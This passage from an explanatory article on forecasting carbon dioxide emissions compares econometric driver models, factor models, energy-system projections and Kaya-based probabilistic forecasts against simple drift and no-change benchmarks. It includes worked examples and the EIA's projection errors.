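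Castle and Hendry say that the coal and oil coefficients are close to the EIA's carbon factors, but the units differ. A tonne of oil contains about 40 million Btu, so burning it releases roughly 2.9 tonnes of CO2, about twice the estimated coefficient of 1.4. The capital stock grew along with oil use for much of the twentieth century, so its coefficient may include some of oil's effect. This doesn't harm forecasts while the two grow together, but it could if Britain's capital stock kept growing while the country gave up oil.

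For forecasting, they rewrote the model in terms of yearly changes:

change in emissions = 1.88 × change in coal + 1.72 × change in oil + 7.16 × change in capital + 0.88 × change in GDP − 0.50 × last year's gap

The gap is the distance from the long-run relation, and half of it closes each year. The equation fits past changes with a typical error of about 9 million tonnes.

In the test on 2014–2017, each forecast used the previous year's actual emissions and the actual coal use, oil use, capital stock and GDP of the year being forecast, which nobody knew at the end of 2013. The errors were small enough to pass a standard test of whether the relation between emissions and these variables had stayed the same. This was a useful result because British coal use was collapsing, but the model took the actual fall in coal use as an input rather than predicting it. Castle and Hendry put "forecasts"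 in inverted commas because the years had already passed.

When the exercise was repeated with data ending in 2008, the forecasts were too high from 2012 onward, even with the correct figures for the drivers (coal, oil, capital and GDP). The data ended before the 2010 shift, so the model couldn't include it. A version that corrected its forecasts using the latest errors stayed accurate.

Castle and Hendry credit the 2010 shift to climate policy, and argue that the recession can't explain it because a larger fall in GDP in 1921–22 caused no such shift. But the equation omits natural gas, which they link to the 1969 shift. A fall in gas use after 2010 would appear as a downward shift whether or not policy caused it. The shift also excludes most of the emissions cuts that policy achieved by reducing coal use, because the coal variable already accounts for them.

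They then ran a test that needed no later data, using a VAR to forecast all five variables together. The table compares the VAR with Cardt, a univariate method that averages several simple forecasts and damps their trends. Errors are in millions of tonnes. Britain emitted around 400 million tonnes a year at the time.

| Method | RMSE | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| VAR with the detected shifts | 29 | 3 too high |
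| Cardt, emissions only | 37 | 20 too high |
| VAR without the shifts | 94 | 83 too high |

Adding four drivers without allowing for the shifts made the forecast much worse than using emissions alone. When it allowed for the shifts, the VAR did somewhat better than Cardt, but a few years of one country's emissions are too little data to show that the difference of 8 million tonnes would last. The estimate of the 2010 shift is also based on only four years of data.

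### The United States: 226 series for 57 years

A forecaster with hundreds of economic series and only a few decades of emissions data has to choose which series to use. In *Modeling, Forecasting, and Nowcasting U.S. CO2 Emissions Using Many Macroeconomic Predictors*, Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman (2019) started with 226 annual series on the US economy, including output, employment, prices, farming, trade, cement and transport. They had only 57 annual growth rates of emissions per person to explain, from 1961 to 2017.

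They began with a separate regression for each series, then searched all combinations of up to four. Industrial production alone explained 54% of the variation in emissions growth. Adding the output of residential utilities, which supply homes with electricity and gas, raised this to a little over 70%. A third variable raised it only to 75% and a fourth to 77%, so they stopped at two. The lasso, a common automatic selection method, kept 15 variables, more than they considered plausible.

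The resulting equation, leaving out corrections for two unusual years, is:

emissions growth per person (%) = −0.15 + 2.00 × industrial production + 1.17 × residential utilities

The two output variables are growth rates, measured in standard deviations from their average. If industrial production grows one standard deviation faster than usual, emissions growth is 2 percentage points higher. The two effects were about the same in 1961–1988 as in 1990–2017, which gives forecasters some reason to expect them to persist.

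Bennedsen and colleagues condensed the 226 series into four common factors, which are weighted averages that capture movements many series share. In a recession, for example, output, employment and imports all fall, and a single factor can represent most of that shared decline. A small VAR forecasts the four factors, the factors give forecasts of the two output variables, and the equation above turns these into a forecast of emissions growth.

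They tested the model on 2001–2017, refitting it each year with one more year of data. The benchmark was constant growth at the historical average, which is the same as a drift model for the logarithm of emissions per person. This table gives each method's RMSE one year ahead, as a share of the benchmark's:

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Repeat last year's growth rate | 1.26 |
| ARIMA-type models of emissions growth | 1.01–1.04 |
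| VAR with the two output variables | 1.05 |
| Common factors alone | 0.81–0.84 |
| Common factors and the two output variables | 0.79 |

A model using only emissions data did not forecast better than a constant-growth benchmark, and neither did a vector autoregression (VAR) that added the two best drivers. Using all 226 series reduced the error by about a fifth, but the advantage over constant growth disappeared in forecasts two years ahead. When the model was given the target year's actual output figures, as in a nowcast, its error was only about a third of the benchmark's.

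Like the simpler methods, the factor model overestimated emissions growth one year ahead. Its forecasts were about 2 percentage points too high on average, roughly the same as with constant growth. Emissions per person were falling for much of the test period, and the extra series mainly helped predict the fluctuations around that decline. The average error in the nowcasts was close to zero.

The test was slightly easier than a real forecast. Bennedsen and colleagues selected the two output variables using data up to 2017, which include all the test years. They also used the latest revised economic data rather than the figures available at the time.

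### The nowcast for 2019

In November 2019, Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that US emissions would fall by 2.6% that year. They clarified in the 2021 journal version that this is a fall per person. They had economic data up to September and averaged those nine months to estimate growth for the whole year. They also used the same equation to make a forecast from data ending in 2018.

| | Industrial production | Residential utilities | Emissions per person |
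|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from 2018 data | +1.9% | +1.8% | −0.8% |
| Nowcast with data to September 2019 | +0.9% | −1.8% | −2.6% |

In the nowcast, industrial production growth was 0.41 standard deviations below its average, and residential utilities growth was 1.37 standard deviations below its average. The equation then gives −0.15 − 0.82 − 1.60 = −2.6%. The forecast differs from the nowcast by 1.8 percentage points entirely because its values for the drivers were wrong.

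Enerdata reports that total energy-related emissions actually fell by 2.8%. If the population grew by about half a percent, emissions per person fell by roughly 3.3%, so the nowcast missed by about 0.7 percentage points and the forecast by about 2.5. The nowcast for 2018 was even closer. Its rise of 2.3% per person matched the actual figures, a 2.9% rise in total emissions and 0.6% population growth. A version of the model whose coefficients could change over time had done equally well in the earlier tests, but its estimate of the 2018 rise was 4.1%.

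The nowcast for 2019 was fairly accurate, but the model contains no direct information about the main cause of the fall in emissions. The EIA attributes 96% of the decline to a change in the fuels that power companies burned, and reports that emissions from coal fell by 14.6% while those from natural gas rose by 3.3%. The model includes utilities' output but not their fuel mix, so a switch from coal to gas at constant output wouldn't change its estimate. Lower output may have partly substituted for this information. In July 2019, the EIA expected coal emissions to fall both because people would use less electricity and because coal would supply a smaller share of it.

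### State-level forecasts over ten years

Bennedsen and colleagues' forecasts lost their advantage after one year, but slow-moving drivers such as population may help for longer. *Forecasting the Path of U.S. CO2 Emissions Using State-Level Information* (Auffhammer and Steinhauser, 2012) compared 27,216 models of emissions per person in the 50 states. The models used different combinations of income, population density, past emissions and time trends, with data from 1960 to 2001. Each model forecast emissions ten years ahead for each year from 1992 to 2001.

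Some models used forecasts of income and population for the target year. The population forecasts were official projections from the early 1980s, which a forecaster at the time could have used. Auffhammer and Steinhauser forecast income by extending each state's past growth. Other models used only the income and population of ten years earlier. None of those models ranked among the best 100, which suggests that even rough forecasts of income and population can be better than old data.

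State data also seemed to help. The best state-level model had a mean squared error 61% below that of the best model fitted to national totals. Its typical error was about 2.4% of US emissions, compared with 3.9% for the national model. The comparison somewhat favours the state-level model, because Auffhammer and Steinhauser picked it from 27,216 candidates and the national one from only 1,632. A larger search is more likely to find a model that fits the test years by luck.

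Their best model still beat several well-known models from earlier studies in a statistical test that accounts for how many models they tried. They also report that, with data to 1990, it would have forecast emissions in 2000 to within 0.4%. This is weak evidence, because 2000 was one of the ten years they used to choose the model.

Their forecast for 2011 was a real test of the model, because they had fitted and selected it on data that ended in 2001. It gave 1,689 million tonnes of carbon, or 6,193 million tonnes of CO2, which is more than the United States' peak annual emissions from energy, 6,003 million tonnes in 2007. A straight line between EDGAR's totals for 2005 and 2015 puts emissions in 2011 at about 5,435 million tonnes, so the forecast was around 14% too high. Extending the growth of the 1990s from 2000 would have given a figure 28% too high, but repeating the 2000 total would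 have given one only 9% too high.

The model was more accurate than a drift forecast but less accurate than a no-change forecast. Income and population were reasonable drivers in the 1990s, when the economy's fuel mix was changing slowly. They contained no information about the shale gas that replaced coal after 2008, and the income forecasts didn't include the recession.

### A linear model against a neural network in Europe

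*A Comparative Study and Forecast of Carbon Dioxide Emissions in EU Countries* (Zhang, 2025) compares two models that use GDP, energy consumption and population to forecast emissions, with data from 1980 to 2022. One is SARIMAX, a linear model that adds outside variables to SARIMA, and the other is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network similar to an LSTM. SARIMAX had the lower average MAE and MSE in tests that moved forward through time.

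Zhang concludes that SARIMAX is better for small samples, which fits Nguyen's finding for Vietnam. Zhang doesn't compare the same models with and without the drivers, so the result doesn't show how much the drivers helped.

Zhang also forecasts that emissions will continue to fall in most EU countries over the next ten years, and takes this as evidence that the EU's climate measures are effective. The forecast can't support that conclusion, because emissions could also fall due to slow economic growth or cheaper renewable energy, and the model contains no policy variable that could separate the effect of policy from these other causes.

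### When added variables make the forecast worse

According to Castle and colleagues, an econometric forecast can succeed only if the system has regularities that are informative about the future and the model captures them without also including irregularities that could swamp them. Adding drivers can help a model capture more regularities, but it doesn't affect whether those regularities persist.

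The most direct problem is poor forecasts of the drivers. In the regression at the start of this section, a lasting rise of 1 percentage point in output growth eventually raises emissions growth by 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1 percentage point. If the forecaster overestimates output growth by that much every year, the emissions forecast will be about 10% too high after ten years, even if the equation is exactly right. A sudden shock can cause an error that large in a single year. US energy-related emissions fell by 11% in 2020, mainly because of the pandemic, according to EIA's *U.S. energy-related CO2 emissions declined by 11% in 2020* (2021). A GDP forecast made in early 2019 could not have accounted for the lockdowns.

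A long list of predictors also makes it easier to mistake chance patterns for real relationships. If none of Bennedsen and colleagues' 226 series were connected with emissions, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 11 apparent connections. A regression with 57 coefficients can fit 57 years of data perfectly and still forecast poorly. Auffhammer and Steinhauser found that the models that best fit past data, by four common measures, had typical forecast errors about three times as large as their best model's. Using a few common factors reduces the risk, but these factors describe the economy in general and may miss something specific to emissions, such as the price of gas.

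Policy can also change the relation between a driver and emissions. British emissions fell by 36% between 2000 and 2019, from 554 million tonnes to 352 million, while GDP grew by 39%. A forecaster in 2000 who knew future GDP exactly, but used an equation from the years when emissions and GDP rose together, would have predicted a rise in emissions. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

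Castle and Hendry tested whether the effects of coal, oil, capital and GDP on emissions stay the same when these drivers change abruptly. They checked whether the shocks and shifts in their emissions equation also appeared in the equations for the drivers. Only disruptions in the 1920s did, so they conclude that the effects stay the same. That is plausible for coal and oil, because burning a tonne of either releases much the same amount of CO2 under any government. It's less convincing for GDP, whose effect on emissions depends on what the economy produces and which fuels it uses.

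GDP and population are easier to forecast than coal use, but their relation to emissions changes when a country switches fuels. Fuel use has a stable relation to emissions, but forecasting it means working out which power stations, vehicles and boilers people will use. Energy-system projections need assumptions about policy and technology to do that.

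## Projections that take policy and technology as inputs

An energy-system projection starts from the equipment that burns fuel. The forecaster counts a country's power stations, vehicles and boilers, works out which ones people will keep, replace or add, and calculates emissions from the fuel they use. If a new law will close a power station in three years, the forecaster can include the closure in the projection immediately, before emissions fall.

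### From demand to emissions

A typical projection repeats four steps for each future year:

1. Estimate demand for electricity, heat, travel and industrial goods from assumed growth in population and income.
2. Update the equipment in service by adding what companies and households buy and removing what they retire. Costs and existing laws affect both.
3. Work out how much each type of equipment runs. Power companies generally use the plants with the lowest running costs first, so fuel prices matter here.
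4. Multiply the fuel burned by the CO2 it releases, and add up the results.

Equipment lasts a long time, which makes part of the future predictable. If cars last 15 years and every new car from next year is electric, about a third of the fleet will be electric after five years. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), a review of the agency's past projections, gives long service lives as one reason the agency has projected energy use more accurately than energy prices. The EIA makes these projections with a large model of the US energy system that takes GDP growth and the oil price as inputs. It buys the GDP projections from a private company.

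### A coal closure before it happens

Suppose a country used 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025: 40 from coal, 30 from gas and 30 from nuclear and renewables. As illustrative figures, coal plants release 0.9 million tonnes of CO2 per TWh and gas plants 0.4 million. Emissions in 2025 were therefore:

40 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.4 = 48 million tonnes

Demand has been growing by 1 TWh a year and gas has met the growth, so emissions have risen by 0.4 million tonnes a year. A law already passed will close half the coal plants at the end of 2028, when new wind farms producing 12 TWh a year are due to open.

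A drift model and a sector calculation both give 49.2 million tonnes for 2028. For 2030, the drift model gives 50.0 million. In the sector calculation, coal supplies 20 TWh of the 105 TWh demand, nuclear and renewables supply 42, and gas supplies the remaining 43. At 0.9 million tonnes per TWh for coal and 0.4 for gas, emissions are 20 × 0.9 + 43 × 0.4 = 35.2 million tonnes, so the drift forecast is 42% too high. The closure would first appear in the 2029 total, which statisticians would publish in 2030.

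But the accuracy of the sector projection depends on its assumptions. This table shows how the projection changes when each assumption is changed separately, and then when three of the changes are combined.

| What happens by 2030 | Coal (TWh) | Gas (TWh) | Nuclear and renewables (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 20 | 43 | 42 | 35.2 |
| Gas is expensive, so the remaining coal plants run more | 26 | 37 | 42 | 38.2 |
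| Demand grows by 3 TWh a year | 20 | 53 | 42 | 39.2 |
| The wind farms are late | 20 | 55 | 30 | 40.0 |
| The government postpones the closure | 40 | 23 | 42 | 45.2 |
| Faster demand, late wind farms and no closure | 40 | 45 | 30 | 54.0 |

In the last case, the drift forecast of 50.0 million tonnes is much closer than the sector projection of 35.2 million.

### Current policies and announced targets

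The closure in this example belongs in a projection under current policies because the law has already passed. A promise to close the other coal plants by 2035 belongs in a projection under announced targets, which assumes that governments keep their promises. The two projections can differ widely. Climate Resource's *One year on* (2026) projects warming of 2.5–2.9°C by 2100 under current policies. The range falls to 2.3–2.6°C if countries meet their 2035 pledges, and to 1.8–2.2°C if they also meet their long-term net-zero targets.

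Targets are often ambiguous. *Understanding the origin of Paris Agreement emission uncertainties* (Rogelj, Fricko and colleagues, 2017) found that different readings of countries' pledges gave a range of estimates for world emissions in 2030. Some targets are also weaker than what a country is likely to achieve anyway. In those cases, Climate Action Tracker (2025) replaces the target with the emissions it expects under current policies.

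A current-policy projection can also go out of date quickly. In March 2022, the EIA projected that, under a wide variety of assumptions, US energy emissions would fall until the mid-2030s and then rise through 2050 if laws didn't change (EIA, 2022). Congress then passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a large package of clean-energy subsidies. The next year, the EIA projected a decline through 2050, with emissions 25–38% below their 2005 level by 2030 (EIA, 2023). Its next outlook, in April 2025, still included the act, according to Synapse Energy's *AEO 2025 highlights the importance of federal-level electricity policies for reducing CO2* (2025). Less than three months later, Congress cut many of the subsidies short.

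Even without new laws, a forecaster has to judge how well a government will carry out existing ones. Gallagher, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Policy gaps for achieving China's climate targets in the Paris Agreement*, projected that China's emissions would probably peak well before 2030 if the country fully implemented its existing policies, completed its power-sector reform and extended emissions trading to more industries. China's emissions have since levelled off, which fits the projection but doesn't show that all these conditions were necessary.

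### Forecasting population, income and carbon intensity separately

Another approach needs no list of power stations or laws. Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues (2017), in *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely*, used a short form of the Kaya identity:

emissions = population × income per person × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity is the CO2 released per unit of GDP. Raftery and colleagues took population from the United Nations' probabilistic projections and forecast the other two with time-series models much like the univariate ones. The logarithm of US income per person follows a random walk with drift. Other countries can catch up with the United States, each at its own speed:

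income gap this year = share of the gap that remains × income gap last year + new shock

The gap is also measured in logarithms. If the share is 0.98, a country closes about 2% of its gap each year. The estimated share was 1 for 110 of the 152 countries, so they keep pace with the United States without catching up.

Raftery and colleagues modeled the logarithm of carbon intensity as a straight line with temporary departures, fitted only to the years after each country's intensity had peaked. This avoids one of the main problems with emissions totals, because carbon intensity has been falling for decades in many countries whose emissions were still growing.

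The model also learns across countries. Raftery and colleagues assumed that each country's parameters come from a shared worldwide distribution, so a country with little data borrows from the experience of others. Suppose one country's data suggest that intensity is falling by 4% a year, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Across all countries the average decline is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Weighting each number by the inverse of its variance gives:

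(4 ÷ 2² + 2 ÷ 1²) ÷ (1 ÷ 2² + 1 ÷ 1²) = 2.4% a year

If the country had a longer record and a standard error of only 0.5 points, the answer would be 3.6%, much closer to its own data. The full model is more complex but works on the same principle. It reduces the risk of projecting a few unusual years in one country into the future, but it can also pull a country that really is different too far towards the average.

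The software forecasts emissions by drawing possible futures for population, income and carbon intensity, multiplying the three together and repeating this many times. The spread of the results gives the prediction interval. In the forecasts for 2100, income accounted for 50% of the uncertainty, carbon intensity for 48% and population for 2%.

Raftery and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to data ending in 1980, 1990 and 2000 and forecasting to 2010 each time. The largest miss was China's surge after 2000, which pushed world emissions well above the median forecast. World emissions still fell inside the 90% interval in all three tests. That is better than the narrow intervals from drift models would suggest, but the three tests share the same final decade.

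The model does not explicitly include future laws. Past policies affect it through the decline in carbon intensity they have already caused, which the model extends at broadly the same rate. Raftery and colleagues also left out the possibility that cheap clean energy would cause a sudden shift away from fossil fuels. Other researchers use judgement to account for such changes. Resources for the Future's *Will Nations Meet the Paris Agreement's Emissions and Temperature Goals?* describes projections that use surveys of experts, whose answers reflect their expectations about future climate policy.

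### Nine years of forecasts against the outcome

*Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2025) compared forecasts based on data up to 2015 with what happened by 2024. The last column adds a no-change forecast.

| | Median forecast | Actual change | Error of the median forecast | Error of a no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
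| World | +5.3% | +5.6% | 0.3% too low | 5% too low |
| United States | +2% | −10% | 13% too high | 11% too high |
| Germany | −2% | −28% | 36% too high | 39% too high |

The world forecast was almost exactly right, but partly because two errors cancelled out. Carbon intensity fell by 25%, more than the median forecast of 20%. World GDP rose by 41%, more than the roughly 32% implied by the median forecasts for emissions and intensity. The University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough to offset economic* (2025) likewise attributes the rise in emissions to faster economic growth than expected.

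For the United States and Germany, the model did about as well as assuming no change. A drift forecast for the United States based on EDGAR's totals for 1990 and 2015 would have been 12% too high, which is about the same error. Splitting emissions into three parts didn't help here because the decline in carbon intensity sped up, and the model could only extend the earlier, slower decline. The US outcome was still within the 90% interval, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model is well calibrated.

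That conclusion is reasonable over nine years but doubtful over 75. With data to 2015, the 90% interval for world emissions in 2100 was 15 to 71 billion tonnes. With data to 2024, it was 7 to 25 billion, with a median of roughly 14 billion, 64% below the 2024 level. Nine more years of data therefore moved the median below the bottom of the earlier interval. A faster decline in intensity changes emissions little over a decade but very substantially by 2100, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the recent pace lasts.

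Jiang and colleagues also used the model to judge national pledges. They converted each pledge into a level of CO2 emissions for 2030 and calculated how often the simulated futures stayed below it. The chance of meeting the updated pledge was 61% for Russia, 22% for Germany, 21% for Britain, 8% for China and 0% for the United States, India and Japan. These probabilities come from past trends, so a law passed in 2024 to meet a pledge would barely affect them. When they instead assumed that every country meets its updated pledge and keeps cutting emissions at the same rate, the chance of keeping warming below 2°C rose from 17% to 53%.

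### The EIA's record on US emissions

The EIA's 2006 outlook came out when US emissions were close to their peak. The next table compares its main projection, the Reference case, with two simple forecasts (figures in millions of tonnes). The no-change forecast keeps emissions at the outlook's 2005 estimate. The drift forecast starts from the same estimate and adds the average yearly change since 1993, the first year in the EIA's published comparison.

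| Year | EIA projection | Drift | No change | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6,365 | 6,293 | 5,967 | 5,576 |
| 2015 | 6,718 | 6,619 | 5,967 | 5,257 |
| 2019 | 7,030 | 6,879 | 5,967 | 5,142 |

For 2019, the EIA's projection was 37% too high, the drift forecast 34% and the no-change forecast 16%. The EIA used a detailed model of the whole US energy system, but its projection followed almost the same line as the drift forecast, which is calculated from two data points.

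The 2006 outlook was typical. The next table gives average errors for every EIA outlook from 2004 on whose target year was 2021 or earlier. The 2004 outlook is the first with at least ten years of earlier data for the drift forecast.

| Horizon | Outlooks | EIA projection | Drift | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2004–2017 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 7.4% |
| 10 years | 2004–2012 | 22.1% | 22.0% | 13.1% |

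The EIA's older outlooks did much better, with ten-year projections in the 1994 to 1998 editions missing by 4.5% on average, compared with 12.0% for a no-change forecast. US emissions were still growing for most of that time, so the projections got the direction right. These comparisons effectively cover only one long rise and one long decline, so they don't show that simple forecasts are generally better. But they are strong evidence that detailed projections can still miss a turning point.

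*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) made a similar comparison for 18 other quantities in the 2003–2014 outlooks, including electricity sales and coal production. Repeating the last value was more accurate than the EIA's projection for ten of them. A straight line through the last seven years was significantly better for eight, although Kaack and colleagues chose the seven-year window because it worked best in the test years. They note that changes in trends during that period favoured a no-change forecast.

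### Where the EIA's errors came from

The EIA's Reference case assumes that current laws stay as they are and that temporary policies end on schedule, and the EIA doesn't present it as a prediction. Across all editions from 1994 on, about 80% of its projections of CO2 emissions were too high, and the average error was 14.6%. The assumption of unchanged laws explains part of the overestimation, because new laws tend to reduce energy use. Congress also repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar power that the EIA had assumed would expire. Since 2007, the EIA's projections have been off by an average of 46% for solar generation and 29% for wind, and most were too low.

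But policy was only part of the error. The 2006 outlook assumed that GDP would grow by about 3.1% a year up to 2015, and it grew by 1.7%. This made projected GDP about 16% too high by 2015. Emissions were 28% too high, so emissions per unit of GDP must have been about 10% too high as well:

1.16 × 1.10 = 1.28

The errors in growth and carbon intensity both raised this projection, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' global forecast they cancelled each other out.

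Nystrom (2025), in *Emissions were supposed to increase*, gives a more detailed breakdown for the Climate Leadership Council, a US policy group. It compares actual emissions in 2022 with a continuation of the trends seen in 2005, which would have raised emissions by 32%. The gap is 2,789 million tonnes:

| Cause | Million tonnes | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Greater energy efficiency | 1,094 | 39% |
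| Switching from coal and oil to gas in power stations | 742 | 27% |
| Slower population and economic growth | 728 | 26% |
| Solar and wind power | 225 | 8% |

The exact shares depend on the method, because a power station that closes in a recession could count under more than one heading. Still, a forecaster in 2005 would have needed to anticipate at least three separate changes. The EIA's record on power generation is consistent with this. Almost 98% of its projections of coal generation since 2007 were too high, by an average of about 49%, and most of its gas projections were too low.

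Fuel prices were harder still to project. The EIA's average error was about 46% for the price of imported oil and 47% for the price of gas to power companies, and gas prices largely determine how much coal those companies burn. Every outlook from 1998 to 2018 projected that the United States would remain a net importer of petroleum through 2020, but it became a net exporter in late 2019. The effect of such errors on projected emissions varies. A wrong oil price may matter little if drivers have no alternative to petrol, but a lot if they can buy an electric car.

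Some outside events can't be predicted confidently enough to include in a projection. A sector model could have estimated how the closure of the Strait of Hormuz would affect oil emissions in 2026, but its users would first have had to assume that the strait would close.

### Ranges built from past errors

Forecasters often show uncertainty with several scenarios, such as high and low oil prices or fast and slow growth. These scenarios don't come with probabilities, and the outcome often falls outside their range. In the test by Kaack and colleagues, only 14% of the actual values fell between the highest and lowest scenarios.

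Global climate scenarios have the same limitation. *Carbon dioxide emission-intensity in climate projections* compares them with past data, but a formal statistical test isn't possible, partly because the scenarios describe possible futures without assigning them probabilities. The study compares growth rates instead of levels because the scenarios start from different values. Researchers have also come to consider the highest scenarios less likely. According to *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, the estimated chance of reaching the most extreme level of warming influence by 2100 fell from more than 10% to less than 1% in 14 years, mostly because researchers lowered their estimates of future emissions.

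Forecasters can use past errors to set a range around a projection without guessing which assumptions might fail. They calculate the standard deviation of earlier projections' errors at each horizon and use it to calculate the range for the new projection. For US emissions, the EIA's errors have a standard deviation of 3.2% one year after the first projected year and 12.2% after ten years. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a projection of 5,000 million tonnes has a 95% range of about 4,700 to 5,300 million after one year and 4,000 to 6,600 million after ten.

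Kaack and colleagues compared four ways of building such ranges, using a score that favors ranges that are narrow and contain the outcome. The normal distribution based on past errors did best for nine of the 18 quantities and beat the EIA's scenarios for all of them. Another method, which uses the spread of past changes in the quantity itself over the same number of years, did best for three quantities and second best for eight. It needs no record of earlier forecasts, so a forecaster with only an emissions series can use it too.

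A standard deviation measures how much errors vary around their average, so it leaves out any consistent bias. The EIA's ten-year projections of emissions were 16% too high on average, and a range centred on the projection doesn't account for this. Shifting the range down by 16% might not help, because Kaack and colleagues found that correcting for past bias made most forecasts worse, as the bias didn't persist.

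The first three ten-year projections in the outlooks since 1994, for 2003, 2004 and 2005, were 3% to 6% too low. A forecaster who used those errors to correct the 2006 outlook would have raised its projection for 2015, which turned out to be 28% too high even without the correction. A range based on the three errors would also have been far too narrow, because none of them came from a period when emissions were falling.
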